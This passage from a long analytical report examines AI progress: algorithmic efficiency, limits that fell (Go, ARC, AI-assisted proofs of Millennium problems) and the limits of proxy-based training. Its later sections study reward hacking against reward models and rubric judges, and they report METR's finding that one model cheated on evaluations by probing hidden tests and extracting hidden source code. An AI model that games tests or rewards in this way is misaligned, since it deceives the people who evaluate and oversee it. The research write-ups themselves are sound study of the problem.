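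- Others use compute better. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on any earlier word, and the network can process all the words of a training text at once. Compute-optimal training balances the size of the model against the amount of text, as Chinchilla did. A mixture of experts divides layers into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so the model can have more parameters without doing more arithmetic.
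- Others change the training signal. Worked reasoning steps and verifiable rewards give the network feedback that ordinary text often lacks. Choosing better training text also belongs here.
- The rest change how people use a finished model. Tools let it search the web or run code. Scaffolding is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and gives it the results of its actions.

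Estimates of algorithmic efficiency miss much of this. Epoch AI lists a rough estimate that individual improvements made after pretraining usually help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, but there is too little public data to work out a yearly trend. A method that makes a task learnable, as the intermediate labels did in the three-image experiment of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is even harder to express as a multiple of compute.

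A change that makes training more stable may also seem to achieve almost nothing in a small experiment. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that the main value of many changes to the model was to make larger amounts of compute usable, since long runs on big networks can break down in many ways.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual methods behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

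Most of the components Gundlach and colleagues tested gave gains of less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. These changes included the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Even after adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

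They then trained networks of various sizes to see whether the gains grow with compute. A transformer with modern components and one with older components improved at nearly the same rate, so the modern one's advantage stayed about constant. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated that the gap was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

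A small difference in slope can produce this effect. Suppose, with invented exponents, that the transformer's reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.06) and the LSTM's to C^(−0.05). Each time the transformer gets 10 times as much compute, the LSTM needs about 16 times as much (10^1.2) to reach the same loss. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows by 58 percent with every tenfold increase in its compute, even if nobody invents anything new.

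Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to a training budget typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer, scaled by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

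The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000 and works out to about 2.1 times a year. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small unmeasured changes might explain the gap. The total also conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that efficiency gains come largely from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so extrapolating their slope to the frontier means extending it by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM's slope. When they varied the gap between the slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain they could explain, though the exact multipliers are sensitive to the size of the gap. They ran no experiments on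 data and left out reinforcement learning.

Estimates that leave out better data could miss much of the progress. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of public model recipes and public training sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. They scored the models on fairly easy questions, and they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge likewise credits data with most of the gains, but sees signs that changes to the algorithms have begun to contribute more.

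### What this does to the split

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress can't be cleanly divided between compute and methods. They estimate that all the methods they counted might together give a gain of only about 20 times at 10^16 operations, compared with 3,360 times at the larger compute budget. The remaining factor of about 170 required both the methods and the compute. The transformer would have been a much smaller advance with the compute available in 2012, and LSTMs trained with 2023 compute would have produced much less progress.

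This is evidence against the view that scaling alone produced past progress, and it also makes forecasts of effective compute less certain. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 treats the three factors as independent, but if spending stopped growing, the 3 would probably shrink as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. It also notes that researchers with a fixed budget might look for methods that suit that budget, as academic laboratories partly do now.

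Limited compute may slow the discovery of new methods too. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A researcher who tested such a method only on small models could easily discard it.

### Whether new methods will keep coming

Algorithms outside neural networks have also been improving for a long time. Ho and colleagues review several studies of this progress. Programs for linear programming, a standard kind of planning problem, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Logic-puzzle solvers written in 2019 did about as well on 1999 hardware as solvers from the early 2000s did on 2019 hardware. But the review also describes many families of algorithms that have hardly improved, so steady progress in one field doesn't guarantee it in another.

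Each advance may also take more work than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) summarises the objections that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that discoveries have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient.

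*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares growth in AI efficiency with growth in research staff. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since late 2022. Tadepalli combines several estimates to conclude that efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. On these figures, each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, with an uncertainty range of about 1.4 to 5.7 times. Efficiency gains that don't depend on scale are far smaller, at about 9 percent a year.

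So the steady progress has depended on very fast hiring. A laboratory of 1,000 people that multiplied its staff by 2.3 every year would have about 4 million people after ten years. At Tadepalli's growth rate, cumulative research doubles about every ten months. If hiring stopped and AI systems didn't supply the extra research effort, new methods would arrive more and more slowly, because the next three doublings would take about 1.2, 2.3 and 4.7 years.

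### Whether "scaling plus whatever is needed" can be refuted

Critics can fairly object that no result could refute a claim that allows for any new method. When a system fails at something, a believer can say that it needs another method, then count a later success as confirmation. The claim may still be true, but past successes support it less strongly than they would support a claim that failures could have refuted.

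The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos suggested judging research programmes by whether their revisions predict anything new. Deep learning has done fairly well by that standard. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it later worked for many other tasks. They also used scaling laws to predict the loss of larger models before anyone had trained them. These successes support the programme as a way of making progress, but they don't show that it will reach superintelligence.

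To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which task a system will do, by what date, and which changes count as modest. One possible rule is that no single change may contribute as much as the transformer did, which would be 72 percent of the measured gain under Gundlach's accounting. If the prediction failed despite continued growth in compute and research staff, "deep learning with additions" would lose some support. Researchers could test "scaling alone" more directly by running a complete training recipe from, say, 2020 with today's compute and seeing which newer abilities appeared.

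One forecast of efficiency shows how specific such a prediction can be. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. In the discussion of Scher's post, the critic predicted that some model would reach the same score by 29 September 2026 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth as many, and gave an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. That date has passed, so anyone with comparable scores and compute estimates can check the prediction.

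## Which predicted limits fell, and what made them fall

The case for superintelligence rests partly on the historical claim that more optimisation and modest new methods have removed deep learning's failures one after another. One way to check this claim is to look at the predictions people have often made about what AI would be unable to do, or how long it would take to pass a particular test.

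### Seven limits that fell

| Task | What people expected, or where AI stood | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said a computer might need a hundred years to beat people | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, 4–1 in 2016 | A new method, with enough compute to use it |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence | Slow progress over 50 years | In a 2020 blind test, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 | A new network design and a large stock of measured structures |
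| School maths word problems | A 2021 extrapolation implied that a score of 80 percent would take 10^16 parameters | A model with 7 billion parameters scored 88 percent in 2024 | Better data, worked steps and reinforcement learning |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet expected that larger language models would not be enough; GPT-4o scored about 5 percent | OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent in December 2024 | Training to reason, and a lot of test-time compute |
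| ARC-AGI-2 | Reasoning models scored a few percent in March 2025 | The best systems passed 50 percent by the end of 2025 | Further development of the same methods |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50 percent at launch in March 2026 | By September, 62.7 percent on the standard software and 99.9 percent on the provider's | Better models, then different software around the model |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 percent in July 2025 | 97.6 percent on a corrected set in September 2026 | Better models, with some unknown help from the correction |

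The forecast about word problems comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained versions of GPT-3 on school problems and extended the score trend to larger models. On that trend, a model would have to be about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3 to score 80 percent. They called the extrapolation naive, and it assumed no change in method. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 model in the table, is 1.4 million times smaller than the forecast required. It had trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on its own attempts. This case supports "deep learning with additions" but counts against "scaling alone", since nobody could have built a model of the size forecast.

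In Go, too, better methods soon achieved more than extra hardware. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee, and it ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older program had used 48. AlphaFold 2 needed a new design too, but it also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades, and few scientific problems have so many known answers.

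Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that memorisation would not be enough to solve them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects each pair and apply it to a new grid. o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at a lower compute setting and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much compute. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came before that last increase in compute.

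ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved both September scores, using a different harness for each. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison with the launch score, so the better estimate of the models' own progress is from 0.50 to 62.7 percent. The other harness added 37 points. A user who only cares whether the whole system works might reasonably prefer the higher score.

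The FrontierMath scores aren't for identical problems, because the organisers corrected the set between tests. Correct solutions may have been marked wrong where the original answer key was faulty, so the earlier scores may have been too low. But this could explain most of a 92-point rise only if about half of the original problems were faulty and the 2025 models had solved nearly all of those.

More compute contributed to all seven results, but every case with good public records also needed a change of method. The methods behind AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 were major advances in their fields, while the later gains on ARC and FrontierMath came from several improvements to the same broad kind of reasoning model.

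### What OpenAI proved about fluids

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. The mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. By early December 2026, AI systems had contributed to serious claims on three. These claims differ a lot in how much of each problem they cover and how well people have checked them.

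The prize question about the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, about as much text as a million novels. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that, if the proof held up, it was by a significant margin the most important one an AI model had found.

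The proof is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that one option in the official problem statement allows such a force, so the proof appears to settle the prize problem as written. However, most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up on its own. In September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears without the force, so OpenAI's method can't answer that question. The system did solve a problem that people had failed to solve, but the problem's wording allowed an easier approach.

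People had also found the general approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years working out how to construct a force that triggers a blow-up. As the mathematician Terence Tao describes it (Tao, 2026), their method starts with one solution and repeatedly adds small, localised waves of higher frequency. The slower parts of the flow amplify each new wave until it dominates, and then the next one is added. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used this approach, with a lot of help from language models, to prove blow-up for a forced fluid without friction. They released their result less than a day before OpenAI released its own.

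Lean checks the formal proof, but not whether a written paper makes the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and a false proof that factored the polynomial incorrectly, and asked the model to translate that proof into Lean. The model wrote a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors instead. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

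Something similar happened with OpenAI's proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean result needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues found other steps where the two use different arguments, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In late November, mathematicians still described the proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

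On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force, which would answer the question most experts care about. The argument depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Until outsiders can check the certificate, the unforced problem is better regarded as open.

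### The October manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October is harder to judge as a whole. Monitor.hr's *Napokon računalo koje* reports that it covers 372 open problems and that the average result took about three hours of reasoning. OpenAI has warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and even a Lean proof is only useful if someone confirms that its formal statement matches the original problem. The number of established theorems is therefore probably smaller than 722. Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It published the output for experts to examine. Genewein and colleagues still list the disproof only as a candidate.

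The Riemann hypothesis has much stronger support. It is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, except for certain well-understood ones. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper.

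The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in it is exactly the Mathlib statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, so an error would have to get past all of these quite different programs. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

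That certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge says the method also proves a more general version. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December nobody had published a complete human-readable account, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. So mathematicians have very good reason to believe the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet explain why it is.

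Here too, a person chose the strategy. Alpöge based it on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on how many times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. He suggested a chain of mathematical transformations as a substitute, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, along with much else that he says he has not yet mastered. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a draft of over 900 pages that attempts a proof without AI. He says it is far from ready. If it succeeds, people were closer to solving the problem without AI than most thought.

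Few people expected any of this so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky, who pointed out that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. It is less clear why these limits fell than it was for Go. Both companies used unreleased models, OpenAI used an enormous amount of test-time compute, people supplied promising strategies, and Lean made it possible to reject bad arguments automatically. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say how much each factor contributed.

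### Limits that still hold

The third prize problem has been only partly solved. Physicists use a set of equations called Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. To solve the problem, mathematicians must show that the theory is mathematically sound, and then that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part on 26 October. A committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says that the proof has no bearing on the mass gap.

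The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, gave a reason to expect the second part, the mass gap, to take longer. The proof of the first part built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If an AI system soon proved the mass gap, it would be much harder to argue that these systems only complete research programmes that people have begun.

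Household robotics has had no success as decisive as those in the table. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. A robot has to practise in real time, with objects that break, and nobody has written down how to fold a shirt in enough detail to control a motor. Some ordinary computer work may also remain difficult. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which involves many people, a long series of decisions and no set of correct answers to check against.

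### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards for treating every success as progress towards human intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the mistake of assuming that after a successful first step, the remaining steps are more of the same. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing taller trees.

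Dreyfus had good examples from early AI. Programs solved simple algebra problems and moved blocks around in tiny simulated worlds, and their makers expected larger versions to handle ordinary life. The methods didn't carry over because they depended on the narrowness of those worlds. Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She noted that people had described the chess program Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general AI, and suggested that common sense might be the unexpected obstacle to it.

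Today's successes are harder to dismiss in this way. The programs of the 1960s each worked in one small domain, whereas the same broad kind of language model now solves grid puzzles, writes software and proves theorems. People also named some of the milestones beforehand. Yudkowsky argues that it was once reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He considers the Riemann hypothesis a better test because people had for decades singled it out as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Critics therefore can't say that enthusiasts chose it after seeing which problems AI could solve.

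But many successes don't show that every further limit will fall. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a chance from past cases. If seven limits out of seven have fallen, and the next ones are of the same kind, the rule gives the next one an 8 in 9 chance of falling. The chance that the next ten all fall is only 8 in 18, or 44 percent. The actual evidence is weaker than seven out of seven, because the table lists only limits that fell. Superintelligence would require nearly all the remaining limits to fall, including some that may not resemble the earlier ones.

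### Selection in what people test

A benchmark needs problems that researchers can score easily, consistently and without much argument, and every case in the table meets that requirement. The rules of Go determine the winner, laboratory measurements reveal a protein's shape, and a grid or a number either matches the answer or doesn't. Lean has made research mathematics similarly easy to score. Reinforcement learning and search also work best on such problems, so the published record contains a disproportionate number of tasks that suit these methods.

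Successes also get more publicity than failures. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted in the September project, so well over half of them went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Some of that other work led to a result on the related Euler equations. Without a full list of attempts and outcomes, nobody can calculate a success rate from the announced proofs.

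Looking only at solved benchmarks leads people to overestimate AI, but selection can also make them underestimate it if they look only at the newest ones. Once models solve a benchmark, researchers lose interest in it and design another that current systems fail. Models did very badly on each new version of the ARC tests when it came out, for example. A near-zero score at launch is partly a result of designing the test that way, so it is weak evidence of how long the test will last.

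Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in a News India Times column that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because they offer plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires experiments on living systems that take years to give a result. He thinks that people naturally apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest, so the remaining problems will be those where intelligence helps less.

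Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". This is close to Mukunda's boundary, but Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks people can test whether AI has become better at making AI. They disagree mostly about how much lies inside the boundary, and whether systems that are very strong inside it could get beyond it. The record supports the second premise well for tasks with a reliable check, where predictions of a lasting limit have done badly. It provides much less evidence either way for other tasks.

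## What happens when success is hard to measure

When developers have no reliable way to check success, they train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result they want. For a chatbot, the usual proxy is a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Because training uses only the score, it makes high-scoring answers more likely even if they are bad.

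*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for all three. If there is no bias, and quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better than average in true quality, on average. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so noise of this kind can't make the results of optimisation worse.

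Results get worse when optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may score answers higher for being longer. Optimisation then makes answers far longer than any in that data, until extra words make them worse but still raise the score.

### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. The experiments needed too many judgements to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller proxies on most of those choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved. They optimised either by best-of-n,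 which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

They tracked how far each method had moved from the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

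Best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

R is zero for the starting model. The constant a reflects the real gains from optimisation, b reflects the harm from the proxy's errors, and both differ between the two methods. The table uses invented constants for best-of-n (a = 1 and b = 0.25).

| Answers generated | Divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
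| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy's score rises throughout, roughly in line with d. Someone who saw only that score would choose the last row, where the winning answer is no better than the first one the model wrote. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, falls to 0.62 at d = 6 and reaches zero at d = 7.4.

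Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the language model could move further before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising divergence had about the same effect as stopping early.

Fresh feedback should help more. Suppose the developers use k proxies in turn, each for an equal share of the distance d, and each new proxy is as good for the current model as the first was for the original. The formula then adds b × d × ln k to the gold score. In the reinforcement-learning example, four proxies used in turn would give a score of 5.1 at d = 7.4, where a single proxy gives zero. This estimate is probably too optimistic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that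 retraining on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. It also reports that over-optimisation occurs in pipelines without a separate reward model.

The experiment leaves out errors in the gold standard itself. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained with human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it. A proxy that perfectly predicted the human evaluators' choices would have rewarded the same behaviour.

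### More comparisons and better judges

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the best gold score that best-of-n could reach. This score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by 40 percent. Doubling the gain available from 300,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10^21 comparisons.

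They also proved an upper limit for a simplified case:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit stops rising with more optimisation once K reaches the logarithm on the right. The derivation assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about that of any other. A judge that had learned what makes a proof valid could grade proofs it had never seen, so the limit wouldn't apply to it. The reward models in the experiments could generalise this way, but their gains still grew slowly over the range tested. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root.

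A larger judge usually helps, but a more accurate judge can train a worse model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. They scored the results with a "gold" model trained on Reddit votes. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the immediate judges trained the better writer, according to the gold model. In another test, a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent accuracy.

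One possible explanation is that during training the writer keeps adapting to the judge's verdicts, and accuracy on a fixed set doesn't measure how well the judge performs under those conditions. But the gold model also answered without reasoning, so it may favour the same kinds of stories as the immediate judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the writers trained by immediate judges won only 42. In one run, 94 percent of the stories from a writer trained by an immediate judge opened with the same line.

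Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found that quality peaked at about the same divergence in both. In the story experiment with reasoning judges, the largest writer model's quality peaked at about update 130, the next largest's at about 320, and the two smallest models' near the end of the run. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

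### Rubrics as a substitute for a check

For open-ended questions in medicine or science, developers often write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a language model check which of them an answer includes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Every 20 updates, they tested it on a separate medical benchmark, using both the judge from training and a stronger one. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around update 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72 percent. In a science version of the experiment, the score from the stronger judge fell by 21.5 points after its peak.

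The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias couldn't explain why its score fell while the other score rose, but an error that grew as the answers changed could. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite the trained model's increasingly template-like answers as further evidence that quality really fell.

Leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each update makes it harder for any single trick to work every time. With half the criteria left out, the score in the science version fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 when none were left out. The peak was only slightly higher.

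Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked which criteria the model was learning to satisfy. When a weak judge graded answers in medicine, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria it newly marked as met early in training and 65 percent later. Often the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. With a strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

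Using a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges that compared the answers without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Even a strong judge that applies a rubric correctly can't give credit for qualities the rubric leaves out.

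### Tasks ranked by their feedback

| Task | What decides success | Time to a verdict | How a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and formal proofs | Exact rules, which a program applies | Usually seconds or minutes | The formal statement may differ from the question people meant |
| Software with tests | Tests that people have written | Seconds to hours | The code may fail in cases that nobody tested |
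| Science with slow experiments | Measurements of the real world | Months or years | The result may be a fluke, or hold only in the laboratory |
| Strategy, management and research taste | Later events, which people have to interpret | Years, if a verdict ever comes | Luck plays a large part, and nobody sees what the alternative would have done |

Current methods need a lot of feedback, so slow feedback is a serious obstacle. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million checked attempts. A laboratory that completed 1,000 experiments a year would take 5,300 years to produce that many results. A system that learned more from each result would need far fewer, but nobody knows how many.

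Noise makes the problem in the last row worse. Suppose one business strategy succeeds 55 percent of the time and another 50 percent. A trial would need about 1,600 comparable companies following each strategy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Few managers see that many outcomes in a career, so people don't get good feedback on these tasks either. Human performance may therefore be easier to beat here, though it would be hard to prove that a machine had done so.

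A good proxy can greatly shorten the wait. Gautam Mukunda recalls in News India Times that the Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their rival Samuel Langley had far more money and also used models as a proxy for flight, but his didn't scale up, which he discovered only when his full-size aircraft fell into the Potomac. AI systems may be able to build better simulations of cells or markets, but people will still have to compare those simulations with slow measurements.

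### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

If training on mathematics and code also made a system better at strategy, the shortage of feedback on strategy would matter much less. There are reasons to expect some benefit. A proof and a business plan both require the writer to track assumptions, notice contradictions and abandon an approach that isn't working. R1-Zero learned to check its work without being directly rewarded for it, and Yuan and colleagues saw some transfer between tasks in experiments with strings of letters.

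R1-Zero remained limited at writing. Checking works better in mathematics, where a model can substitute its answer back into the equation. A model that reviews its own business plan has to rely on the same judgement that produced the plan. Maths problems also come with a stated goal, so solving a million of them gives a model little practice in choosing which problems are worth solving, which is a large part of what people mean by research taste.

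The rubric experiments suggest that transfer can occur at first and then stop. Yang and colleagues trained a model on one set of medical questions and tested it on another set with different rubrics. The model improved on both sets for the first 240 updates. Further training lowered the quality of its answers on the second set, while its reward on the first stayed close to the maximum. Both sets were about medicine, so they were much more alike than algebra and management are.

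Researchers could test this directly by training a model only on mathematics and code, then comparing it with the version from before that training on real decisions made after its training data ends, such as which of two research projects to fund. They would then wait to see how the projects turned out. The test would be slow and noisy, for the reasons in the last row of the table, but a clear improvement would be strong evidence that checkable tasks can teach more general judgement.

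### Three readings for one model

Measurement can also fail on tasks that a program scores. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

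The result depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

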